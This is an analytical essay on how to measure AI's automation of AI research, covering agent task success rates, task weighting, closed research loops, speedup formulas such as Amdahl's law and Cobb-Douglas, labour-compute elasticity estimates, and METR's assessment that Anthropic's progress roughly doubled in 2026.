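Launching a training run and monitoring it are closely related jobs, often done by the same engineer, but agents succeeded more than twice as often at monitoring. Broader categories hide such differences. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A forecaster who saw only these three figures might conclude that agents are moderately good at everything.

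The low rate for environments limits how far automation can delay the flattening of reinforcement learning. At 29%, people still have to find and repair or discard most of what the agents produce. That may be worthwhile when checking an environment takes minutes and building one takes days. But a faulty environment that looks sound can teach the model the wrong thing, and the harm from missing it may outweigh the labour saved.

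The level of automation for a type of task depends on how often researchers delegate it to agents, as well as how often the agents succeed. If researchers rarely delegate it, agents could succeed 90% of the time and still do little of the work. If researchers instead sent agents every serving-code task, kept the quarter that succeeded and redid the rest, agents would do a substantial share of the work with a success rate of only 25%.

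The rates also depend on what researchers choose to delegate, as OpenAI warns. Suppose researchers delegate 100 easy tasks and agents complete 60. Later, they give better agents 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and the agents complete 80 of the easy tasks and 30 of the hard ones. The overall success rate has fallen from 60% to 55%, even though the agents have improved and are doing more of the work. If researchers instead learn which tasks agents fail at and stop delegating them, the success rate rises without any improvement in the agents. Giving each new model the same set of tasks would separate improvement in the agents from changes in what researchers delegate, although the set would gradually become less like the company's current work.

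OpenAI's September report measured agents' success up to July by using an AI classifier to judge whether they had completed each task. It used the estimated time a person would need as a proxy for difficulty. The results exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Such tasks are probably more common in open-ended research, where a result can look convincing for weeks before somebody finds the mistake, so excluding them may make agents look more reliable than they are.

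Some evidence does not depend on a classifier. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for technical help on one of the main internal channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, the requests have not moved to another channel staffed by people. Attendance also declined during 2026 at office hours where teams helped researchers with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This fits the high success rate for technical questions and suggests that agents have replaced some of the help researchers used to get from colleagues.

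The September report also sorts agents' output by type of work. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of words that models produce. This exaggerates the gap between planning and other work, because fixing a bug can take thousands of lines of output and recommending that a project be abandoned takes one sentence.

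### Grading judgment

Planning and the choice of experiments are harder to grade because it may take months to learn whether a decision was good. One approach is to ask AI to predict results that researchers already know. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks and in some cases outperformed human experts. This tests one useful part of research taste, but not whether AI can come up with the two ideas or notice that neither is worth the computing power. A benchmark score is also a much clearer outcome than most researchers get.

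Researchers at OpenAI still think their own judgment is better than AI's. Infobae reported that one of them had no confidence this would last. These answers describe the researchers' current experience and are a poor guide to how soon it will change. People may also overrate a skill that is central to their job.

The same contrast between execution and judgment appears in a much smaller organisation. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model with about 7.4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. A team at two Chinese research institutes, Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence, trained it from scratch, using agents in every stage from preparing data to deployment. The agents shared a library of scripts, procedures and records of past debugging. Nine core contributors then rated how autonomously the agents had worked in eleven categories of task,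 with levels ranging from 2 to 4. They rated autonomy higher in experimentation, monitoring and deployment than in the design of the architecture and learning algorithms.

One of the team's architecture decisions helps to explain the difference. The team wanted to process long texts more efficiently by having most layers look only at nearby words. It compared six designs, training each on 10 billion tokens with the same hardware and budget. The design with three local layers per global layer had the lowest prediction error, 1.92, but the team chose the design with five, which had an error of 1.93 and ran fastest. Agents can launch and monitor such runs and collect the results with little help. Somebody still has to decide which designs to test and whether a small loss of accuracy is worth the extra speed, which depends on what the model is for.

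The ZGCM-1 team concludes that describing autonomy for each task is better than giving the whole process one label. Its ratings are a useful addition to Anthropic's because the people who did the work assigned them. But nine people were rating a workflow they had built. A small team training a small model also avoids many of the difficulties of a frontier company, where a failed run can waste a large cluster's time and hundreds of people may change the same code.

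### What to count

A company that has graded all its tasks still has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week writing code, 10 watching runs, 6 analysing results and 4 choosing experiments. AI now leads the coding and the monitoring, and supervising it takes 3 hours. AI leads half of the work if the company counts tasks, 75% if it counts the hours the tasks used to take, and only 23% if it counts the hours the researcher spends now, because 10 of those 13 hours go to analysing results and choosing experiments, which AI does not lead.

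All three percentages are correct, but they will change differently as AI improves. If supervision comes to take only one hour, the last figure falls to 9%, so a company that weighted tasks by its staff's current hours would report less automation as its AI got better. Using the earlier hours avoids this problem and better reflects how much labour AI has replaced. But those weights become outdated, because they give nothing to new tasks and too much to tasks that no longer matter.

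Another problem with a simple count is that it depends on how finely the work is divided. Epoch AI splits tasks that need taste more finely than others. AI is weaker at these tasks, so the splitting lowers the share of tasks that count as automated, even though the research itself is the same. Anthropic's hierarchy has about six times as many detailed headings as Epoch AI has tasks, so percentages based on the two lists would not be comparable.

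The hours a task takes do not measure its importance either. Researchers may choose the design for a large training run in one afternoon, but a wrong choice may waste months of computing power. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. The few tasks that AI does not lead may therefore eventually matter more than all the others.

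Anthropic's figures on computing power show how much the measured extent of automation can depend on the unit. According to Raj, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for the company's AI research in one week of July 2026, and about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. If these figures are exact, AI-driven research used at most half of the total, because otherwise its safety work alone would have used more computing power than all the company's safety work. Anthropic calls the estimates conservative, so this limit is approximate. A company in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work may still use much of its computing power for research that people drive.

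### Averages that hide a closed loop

A company might have ten lines of research, each made up of ten equally important tasks, with AI leading 26 of the 100. If those 26 were spread evenly, with two or three in each line, people would be closely involved at several points in every project. AI could instead lead all ten tasks in two of the lines and only six across the other eight. The company would report 26% in both cases, but in the second, two lines could go from an idea to a finished improvement with people only supervising and approving.

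Making code run faster on AI chips is a plausible candidate for such a line, because a computer can check both the speed and the output. If the improvements make the company's AI cheaper to run, the company can afford more agents to look for further improvements. This loop could be running long before the average looks high, which is one reason Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report any line in which AI leads every task.

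Such a loop might not speed up research as a whole, because faster code helps only until something else limits progress, such as a shortage of good ideas. Still, a forecaster who sees only the average cannot tell whether the company already has a loop or is close to one.

### Measures that would catch the errors

Several of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose would correct these mistakes. They argue that companies should use the metrics together, since each has weaknesses that others can make up for.

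To weight tasks properly, a company needs to know how its researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations develop time-tracking software for this. The records are more useful alongside researcher headcounts. At OpenAI, documented contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. TechRadar reports that the company attributes this both to hiring and to existing staff changing what they work on, so the total alone could not show how far AI had freed people from other tasks.

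The number of researchers, the distribution of computing power and capital's share of research spending are easier to collect and don't require a task list. If AI is replacing human labour, a company should spend a growing share of its research budget on chips rather than salaries. This would help check an index that AI has graded, although chips' share of the budget also rises when a company buys them for larger training runs unrelated to automation.

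Two other metrics would help to find a closed loop: how a company uses AI in high-stakes decisions, and what its AI systems have permission to do. If agents in one line of research may choose experiments, use computing power and merge their own code without asking, a list of permissions will show it even when the company's average automation level is low. Chan and colleagues also propose reviewing finished work to see how well oversight performed, though this takes more effort than their other oversight measures. They would be particularly concerned if AI's part in high-stakes decisions and the number of defects in its work increased together.

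A company could test the grades by running randomised trials that compare people and AI on the same research tasks. Trials are expensive, so a cheaper option is to survey staff on how much more productive they believe they are with AI. Chan and colleagues recommend using both evaluations and surveys to track safety research separately from capabilities research, because AI may speed up one more than the other.

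Companies may be unwilling to publish some of this. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with the results combined into industry-wide totals. Totals would protect commercial secrets, but they would make a closed loop even harder to detect than a company's own average does. To detect one, a government would need each company's figures, broken down by line of research, even if it published only the totals.

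## Turning automated tasks into a research speedup

A company that knew how automated each research task was would still need a rule for converting those levels into a research speedup. Under some rules, research speeds up gradually as automation increases, while under others it speeds up little until AI takes over the last few tasks. If most of the acceleration comes at the end, a single date may describe it quite well.

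### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes one unit of time without AI, and task *i* takes a share *s*ᵢ of that time. If AI makes the task *g*ᵢ times as fast, it now takes *s*ᵢ/*g*ᵢ. Adding up all the tasks gives the new length of the project, and dividing the old length by the new one gives the speedup:

speedup = 1 / (*s*₁/*g*₁ + *s*₂/*g*₂ + … + *s*ₙ/*g*ₙ)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much faster a computer system will run if they improve only part of it.

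A hypothetical research team spends 40% of its time coding, 25% running experiments, 15% analysing results and 20% choosing research directions. AI makes these tasks ten times as fast, one at a time and in that order. Once coding is faster, a project takes 0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64 of its original time, so the speedup is 1/0.64, or 1.56. Faster experiments raise the speedup to 2.41, and faster analysis raises it to 3.57. It jumps to 10 when AI also speeds up the choice of directions.

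The first three tasks used to take 80% of the team's time, but speeding them up brings less than 30% of the total gain. Even if a more powerful AI did all three instantly, the team would work only five times as fast, because choosing directions would still take a fifth of the original time.

### When researchers can change the mix of tasks

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same amount of every task. In practice, researchers can substitute some tasks for others. When code takes little effort to write, a researcher might test five ideas instead of spending a week deciding which one is best.

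The most common way to represent this is the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists use to describe how several inputs combine to produce an output. It multiplies the speedups of the separate tasks together, after raising each to the power of its time share:

speedup = *g*₁^*s*₁ × *g*₂^*s*₂ × … × *g*ₙ^*s*ₙ

For the same four tasks, it gives speedups of 2.51, 4.47, 6.31 and 10. Automating coding alone now more than doubles the pace of research, and automating the last task raises the speedup by 58% instead of nearly tripling it.

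Both rules are special cases of the constant-elasticity formula:

speedup = [*s*₁ × *g*₁^(*σ*−1) + *s*₂ × *g*₂^(*σ*−1) + … + *s*ₙ × *g*ₙ^(*σ*−1)]^(1/(*σ*−1))

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the cost of one task falls by 1% relative to another, researchers do about *σ*% more of it relative to the other. At *σ* = 0 they cannot change the mix, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As *σ* approaches 1, the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas. The table applies the formula to the four tasks.

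| Tasks that AI has made ten times as fast | *σ* = 0 (Amdahl's law) | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.56 | 1.89 | 2.51 | 4.60 |
| Coding and experiments | 2.41 | 3.24 | 4.47 | 6.85 |
| Coding, experiments and analysis | 3.57 | 4.87 | 6.31 | 8.20 |
| All four | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The formula assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way gets the most research done. After AI makes coding ten times as fast, the best share of time to spend on it is 6% if *σ* is 0, 17% if it is 0.5, 40% if it is 1 and 87% if it is 2. A company that tracked its researchers' time could therefore learn something about *σ*.

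### How large the last step is

Under Amdahl's law, automating the last task multiplies the total speedup by 1 + *s*(*g* − 1), where *s* is that task's share of the original time and *g* is how many times as fast AI makes each task. In the example, *s* is 0.2 and *g* is 10, so the total speedup rises by a factor of 2.8, from 3.57 to 10. If AI made each task 100 times as fast, automating the last one would raise the total speedup from 4.8 to 100. But if the last task took only 1% of the original time and AI made each task ten times as fast, automating it would raise the total speedup by only 9%.

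A single date therefore works best when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, AI is very fast at the tasks it can do, and the last task takes up a sizeable part of researchers' time. AI also has to master that last task quickly. If AI at first only doubled the speed of choosing research directions, the overall speedup under Amdahl's law would rise from 3.57 to 5.56. It would reach 8.33 when AI made that task five times as fast, which could take years.

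The calculation also assumes that AI labour is plentiful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, people and AI systems work at the same time, and the AI systems run on a fixed stock of chips, so automating more tasks leaves fewer chips for each one. Suppose the chips supply nine times as much labour as the human researchers do, and *σ* is 0. Research runs at twice the human-only pace when AI can do half of the tasks, five times the pace at 80%, and ten times at 90%. Automating the last 10% doesn't speed up research any further, because people can already do those tasks without slowing the rest.

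This result depends on AI doing the last tasks no better than a large enough group of people would. Tadepalli treats better work on a task as equivalent to more work on it. If AI could choose research directions that no number of people would have found, automating that choice might still bring a large jump.

With unlimited AI labour, the tasks left to people would set a ceiling on the speedup. If those tasks made up 20% of the original work, the ceiling would be 5 at *σ* = 0, 25 at *σ* = 0.5, and about 62 at *σ* = 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption. There would be no ceiling if *σ* were 1 or more. Tadepalli took 0.61 from an earlier model of AI's economic effects, not from a measurement of AI research, and considers values between 0 and 0.83.

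Acceleration can also arrive suddenly and then stop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider a case where the cost of training depends on two algorithms and AI can improve only one. If each algorithm accounts for half of the cost, making one ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and improving that algorithm further could never raise the overall gain above 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". A forecaster could easily mistake the start of one for a lasting acceleration.

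### What eight times as much code implies

Applying any of these formulas to a real company requires knowing how much AI has sped up each task, which companies rarely measure. Thomas Kwa (2026), writing on METR's website, tries to estimate the labour speedup at Anthropic from the eightfold rise in code merged per day there.

He makes four main assumptions: researchers spent half their time coding before AI, AI has not sped up the rest of their work, a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and researchers divide their time to maximize research progress. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives a labour speedup of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

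Surprisingly, Kwa's answer hardly depends on *σ*. Kwa distinguishes the increase in code output, which Anthropic reports, from the increase in code written per hour of coding, which it does not. If coding and other work are hard to substitute, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it, so output could have risen eightfold only if AI had made each hour of coding far more than eight times as productive. If the two are easy to substitute, researchers spend more time coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough. Harder substitution therefore implies a larger gain per hour, but it also means that a given gain speeds up research less, and these two effects nearly cancel out.

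| *σ* between coding and other work | Implied speedup of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

This is partly luck, because the effect of a small change in *σ* disappears when output has risen by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that. If code output rose thirtyfold, the same method would give a labour speedup of 5.5 at *σ* = 1 but only 3.5 at *σ* = 0.5.

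Kwa also uses the figures to argue against strict bottlenecks within a researcher's job. If *σ* were 0, even instant coding could at most double code output, because researchers would have only twice as much time for the other half of each project. Kwa thinks it reasonable to believe that AI has made coding less than 23 times as fast and that contributors still spend more than 17% of their time on it, which would put *σ* at 0.5 or above. However, someone confident that coding cannot replace other work could accept the same figures and conclude that Anthropic's staff are writing a lot of code that does little for research.

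The assumed share of researchers' time spent on coding matters more than *σ*. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, and he admits to substantial uncertainty. Using the 40% from the four-task example lowers the Cobb-Douglas estimate to 2.3. At one third, the estimate is exactly 2, so his conclusion that the labour speedup exceeds 2 holds only if coding took up more than a third of researchers' time.

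Kwa also tests what happens if AI helps less with high-stakes code. He supposes that if AI speeds up routine coding by a factor of *g*, it speeds up high-stakes coding only by the cube root of *g*. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, the eightfold rise implies that routine coding is now about 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding about 2.8 times as fast. The labour speedup is then 2.49. It stays between 2.33 and 2.66 if routine coding used to take up between 30% and 90% of coding time.

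The most serious objections are about the code itself. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten open-source developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when allowed to use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be (Kwa's central figure, which he calls "sketchy"), the real increase is 4.4-fold, and the version with two kinds of code gives a labour speedup between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the earlier level, and output has more than tripled since.

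Researchers may also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single check. The formulas account for some of this, since each extra line is worth less when *σ* is low, but they don't account for code people write because it has become fun or because a manager can easily count it. The eightfold figure also covers everyone who merges code at Anthropic, and some of that code is presumably for products and does nothing for research.

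Several moderate discounts together can bring the estimate below 2. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it has almost no value, real output has risen 2.7-fold and the Cobb-Douglas estimate is 1.6. Kwa acknowledges that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him. His own central estimate is about 2.5, already below the simple result. The estimate could also be too low, because AI probably helps with more than code. If it made the rest of researchers' work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

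### Why progress speeds up less than labour

Even a reliable estimate of the labour speedup would not measure how much faster research progresses, because faster researchers still have the same chips for their experiments. They can run smaller experiments or choose them more carefully, but each extra hour of labour then achieves less.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* converts a labour speedup into a speedup in AI progress. Mythos is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose documentation reported a fourfold productivity gain among staff. Redwood models the pace of research as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so a fourfold labour speedup with the same compute makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood estimates that only about two thirds of AI progress comes from research on better algorithms. The rest comes from larger training runs,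 which faster researchers do not affect, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast.

Redwood Research also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give progress speedups of 1.3 and 2.1 for the same fourfold labour speedup. Spending offers a rough check on the exponent. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs for its research, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. This suggests an exponent nearer 0.3 than 0.55, although the cost of training a model is not quite the same as a research budget.

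Anthropic seems to expect even less from labour. In the Mythos documentation, it estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed. If the observed gain was fourfold, the required gain is roughly 40-fold, compared with only 5.3-fold under Redwood Research's formula. The formula would need a labour exponent of about 0.25 to match Anthropic's figure. Redwood Research is very sceptical of Anthropic's claim, but suggests that the staff survey may have captured general impressions instead of a well-defined speedup, in which case the two figures are not comparable.

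Making every researcher twice as fast speeds up research much more than doubling the number of equally good researchers, because some work has to happen in sequence and large teams duplicate effort. Kwa and Redwood Research both estimate AI's contribution as an equivalent increase in researchers' speed, so a forecaster who put the number of AI agents into the same formula would overestimate the acceleration.

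AI labour also uses compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share may have started very small, but chips that run agents cannot run experiments at the same time. If agents use enough of them, adding more AI labour will worsen the shortage of compute for experiments.

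### Estimates of how well labour replaces compute

An exponent of 0.55 describes the effect of labour when labour and compute are close to their present balance. The effect of much larger increases in labour depends on a second elasticity of substitution, between labour and compute.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used companies' purchases to try to estimate how easily compute can replace labour. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each of one company in one year. When salaries rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep the same mix.

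Their first calculation measures compute in the usual way, as a quantity of processing, and gives an elasticity of 2.58. This means that a 10% rise in salaries relative to compute prices goes with a rise of about 28% in compute per employee. The second calculation allows for the possibility that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's best model, so it counts how many experiments of that size the company could run. It gives an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

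The two calculations disagree because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to salaries because frontier models grew so quickly. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the relevant input is compute, they were shifting their spending towards something that was getting cheaper, as they would if it were a good substitute for labour. If the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, they were spending more on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

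The difference is small now but would become enormous if AI supplied far more labour. The illustrative table shows how many times as fast research would go if compute stayed fixed and labour kept its current exponent of 0.55.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | 4 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 13 |
| 2.58 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 41 |

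With four times the labour, elasticities of 0.5 and 2.58 give fairly similar results, and current measurements of progress are too imprecise to tell them apart reliably. With 100 times the labour, the results differ by a factor of nearly 20. Forecasts that extrapolate from today's speedups to full automation therefore depend on an elasticity that can barely be estimated from those speedups.

Whitfill and Wu's data are not enough to determine which calculation is right. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company's was one third of its training compute in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio, such as a half or a tenth, would not matter. But if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the one for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong because it effectively depends on the number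 of such experiments staying constant.

Whitfill and Wu point out a problem with the higher elasticity estimate of 2.58. Controlling for the size of training runs cut it to about zero, but should not have changed it if ordinary compute were the right measure. The drop is weaker evidence than it seems because they had calculated research compute from training compute, which made the added variable almost the same as the one they were trying to explain.

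The higher estimate also depends heavily on the choice of data. It falls to 1.49 with data only from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. The paper describes the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar, but 1 is the dividing line in its model. Below 1, fixed compute limits research effort however much labour AI supplies. The 0.89 estimate is only about one standard error below 1, so the true value could be on either side.

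Later work has not produced a better estimate. Whitfill and Wu contributed to the September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Tadepalli's value of 0.61 is not a substitute, because the compute in that model is for running AI researchers, not experiments.

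Without good data, people have relied on thought experiments and interviews. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with today's compute but fewer researchers and much less time for them to work. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make far less progress should also expect a company with a huge number of fast AI researchers to make far more. This works well against the idea that labour hardly matters, but it is weaker if labour and compute must be combined in fixed proportions. In that case, a sensible company would already have just enough researchers to use its chips, so losing some would slow it down and adding more would not help.

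The researchers Forethought interviewed described several ways around a shortage of compute for experiments. AI could design experiments better, run them at smaller scale, or concentrate on improvements that don't need large experiments, such as better software for connecting a model to its tools. They thought abundant AI labour might make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast. The lower end of that range would fit an elasticity of about 0.5, while the upper end would require labour to replace a great deal of compute.

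### The dispute over the last human tasks

Compute and the tasks that AI cannot do are both possible bottlenecks. Experts at Georgetown's July 2025 workshop disagreed about whether those tasks would hold back research for long. According to the January 2026 report by Toner and colleagues, participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier.

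In the faster scenario, AI at first makes research perhaps 20% more productive. As it takes over more of the work, productivity rises to 10 times, then 100 times and eventually 1,000 times its original level. Some tasks are harder to automate, but research is by then so fast that AI can soon do them too. In a slower scenario, which Toner and colleagues name after Amdahl's law, AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people still think up new research programmes and operate the data centres. The tasks left to people limit the speed of research, and people remain closely involved.

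In the four-task example, both sides could accept a speedup of 3.57 once AI has taken on coding, experiments and analysis. One side would expect the speedup to reach 10 soon afterwards, while the other would expect it to stay below 5, however fast AI became at those three tasks. The speedup up to that point is the same under both forecasts, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

A central disagreement is whether the tasks AI has already automated resemble the ones that remain. Those who expect slower progress argue that the automated tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so success at them is weak evidence about how AI will handle work with vague goals and no clear test. Those who expect faster progress reply that an apparent limit may have a simple cause. For example, at the time of the workshop, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Some saw this as a sign of limited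 general intelligence, while others blamed poor software tools and expected rapid improvement once someone fixed them.

Toner and colleagues conclude that new evidence may not settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away results that seem to contradict it. If nobody has yet run into a serious bottleneck, there may be none, or research may not have reached it. The argument about checkable tasks gives a good reason to expect delays, since reinforcement learning works best where a computer can mark the answer. Predicting a lasting bottleneck requires the stronger claim that no later training method will teach AI the remaining tasks.

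Humans could also keep a large share of the work because the work itself changes. In the "expanding pie" model, the speedup might not reach 10x even if AI mastered choosing research directions. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether people take on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones.

They also suggest timing how long AI takes to move from engineering to conducting experiments, then to proposing ideas, and then to setting strategy. If each step took less time than the one before, a long delay at the last step would be less likely. But they knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or setting strategy, and they warn that evidence of progress on the hardest tasks may not appear until shortly before full automation.

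## Measuring the speedup so far

Outsiders can already check whether partial automation has sped up research, although nobody can measure the effect of automating the last tasks until it happens. The most detailed check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which contains the twofold figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite. METR asked whether the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from AI.

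### METR's access to Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time employees and held about fifteen interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, counts of merged code, and past estimates of how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms used computing power and data. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met them often and helped with the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

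Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. So although METR could analyse the company's data independently, it mostly had to trust that Anthropic had collected the data properly.

METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contribution.

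### An index of well-specified tasks

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number for each model. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, but a combined index can still compare old and new models because it includes both easier and harder benchmarks. Anthropic's version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

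METR compared how many points a year Anthropic's models gained on benchmarks before and after October 2025. They have gained points 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

The points on such an index have no natural unit, so if models gain twice as many points per year, their usefulness does not necessarily grow twice as fast. METR saw some evidence that growth in the index had at times understated growth in real-world effects, but it could also overstate it. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define.

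This is a serious limit because reinforcement learning also works best on tasks that are easy to grade. The index may therefore rise fastest in the areas where Anthropic trains its models hardest. Choosing which experiments should get computing power isn't easy to grade, so Anthropic's pace on the index could double without its models' research taste improving any faster than before.

Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning its newest models score close to the maximum. Fewer questions separate one new model from the next, so the recent trend is harder to measure than the earlier one.

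### Estimates from 1.1 to 2.9

Overall, METR concludes that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes this range as the one in which the real figure could lie, while thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* calls it a confidence interval. METR describes it more loosely, as the judgment of most of the staff who worked on the project, some of whom disagreed with one another. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is a statistical result, but it applies only to the index and to one way of analysing it. Other analyses of the same benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

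The measured speedup can depend heavily on the date chosen for the break between the old trend and the new one. In Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, growth after the break was 1.86 times as fast as before if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it came at the later Opus 4.6. When only a few models come after the break, one strong model can change the slope a great deal.

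The estimated speedup also depends on which models are included. Infobae reports that Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, which finished training between July and October 2026.

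The unreleased models favour a steeper line than the old trend, which would mean the pace of progress has increased, although three models from about four months are not much evidence for a slope. On a sceptical reading of the public data, Mythos was a one-off jump and the pace has otherwise stayed the same, so later models should lie on a line parallel to the old trend. thezvi accepts that someone who saw only the released models could defend this reading, but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out.

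Another objection concerns the old trend. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case the company was already progressing faster than the index suggests and has accelerated less. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the figure from its own models is the better guide.

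METR also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company that adopts an important training method later than its rivals will appear to progress slowly at first and then quickly as it catches up, even if AI does none of the research. The public evidence does not rule out some catching up at Anthropic. Catching up would be a larger problem for the claim that AI progress has doubled everywhere, but METR does not make that claim.

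### Separating AI from other causes

A real acceleration can also have causes other than AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's public index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, about as large an acceleration as METR measured at Anthropic. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. AI agents could do very little research at the time, so a better training method is a far more likely cause than automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports this explanation. Three of its four measures sped up, and the trend for reasoning models was roughly two to three times as fast as for other models.

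METR could at least rule out faster growth in computing power as an explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic. Larger training runs produce better models, but if training compute grows by the same factor every year, it should add roughly the same number of index points every year. Compute could explain an acceleration only if its growth rate had risen. METR had Anthropic's figures and is confident that the rate did not rise.

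METR then had to explain where the extra progress came from. Its staff had thought a clear acceleration unlikely because research gets harder over time and depends on compute. Progress could speed up only if some other input grew remarkably fast, and Anthropic's use of AI had grown that fast. The interviews and surveys were also consistent with AI doubling the pace. METR concludes that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration today, and Bot Mutiny gives its rough guess as 80%. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

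The 80% figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, because there was no comparison case in which Anthropic did the same research without AI. More staff, more compute for experiments or one unusually good idea could also speed up progress. METR had data on some of these inputs, but readers cannot see how it weighed them.

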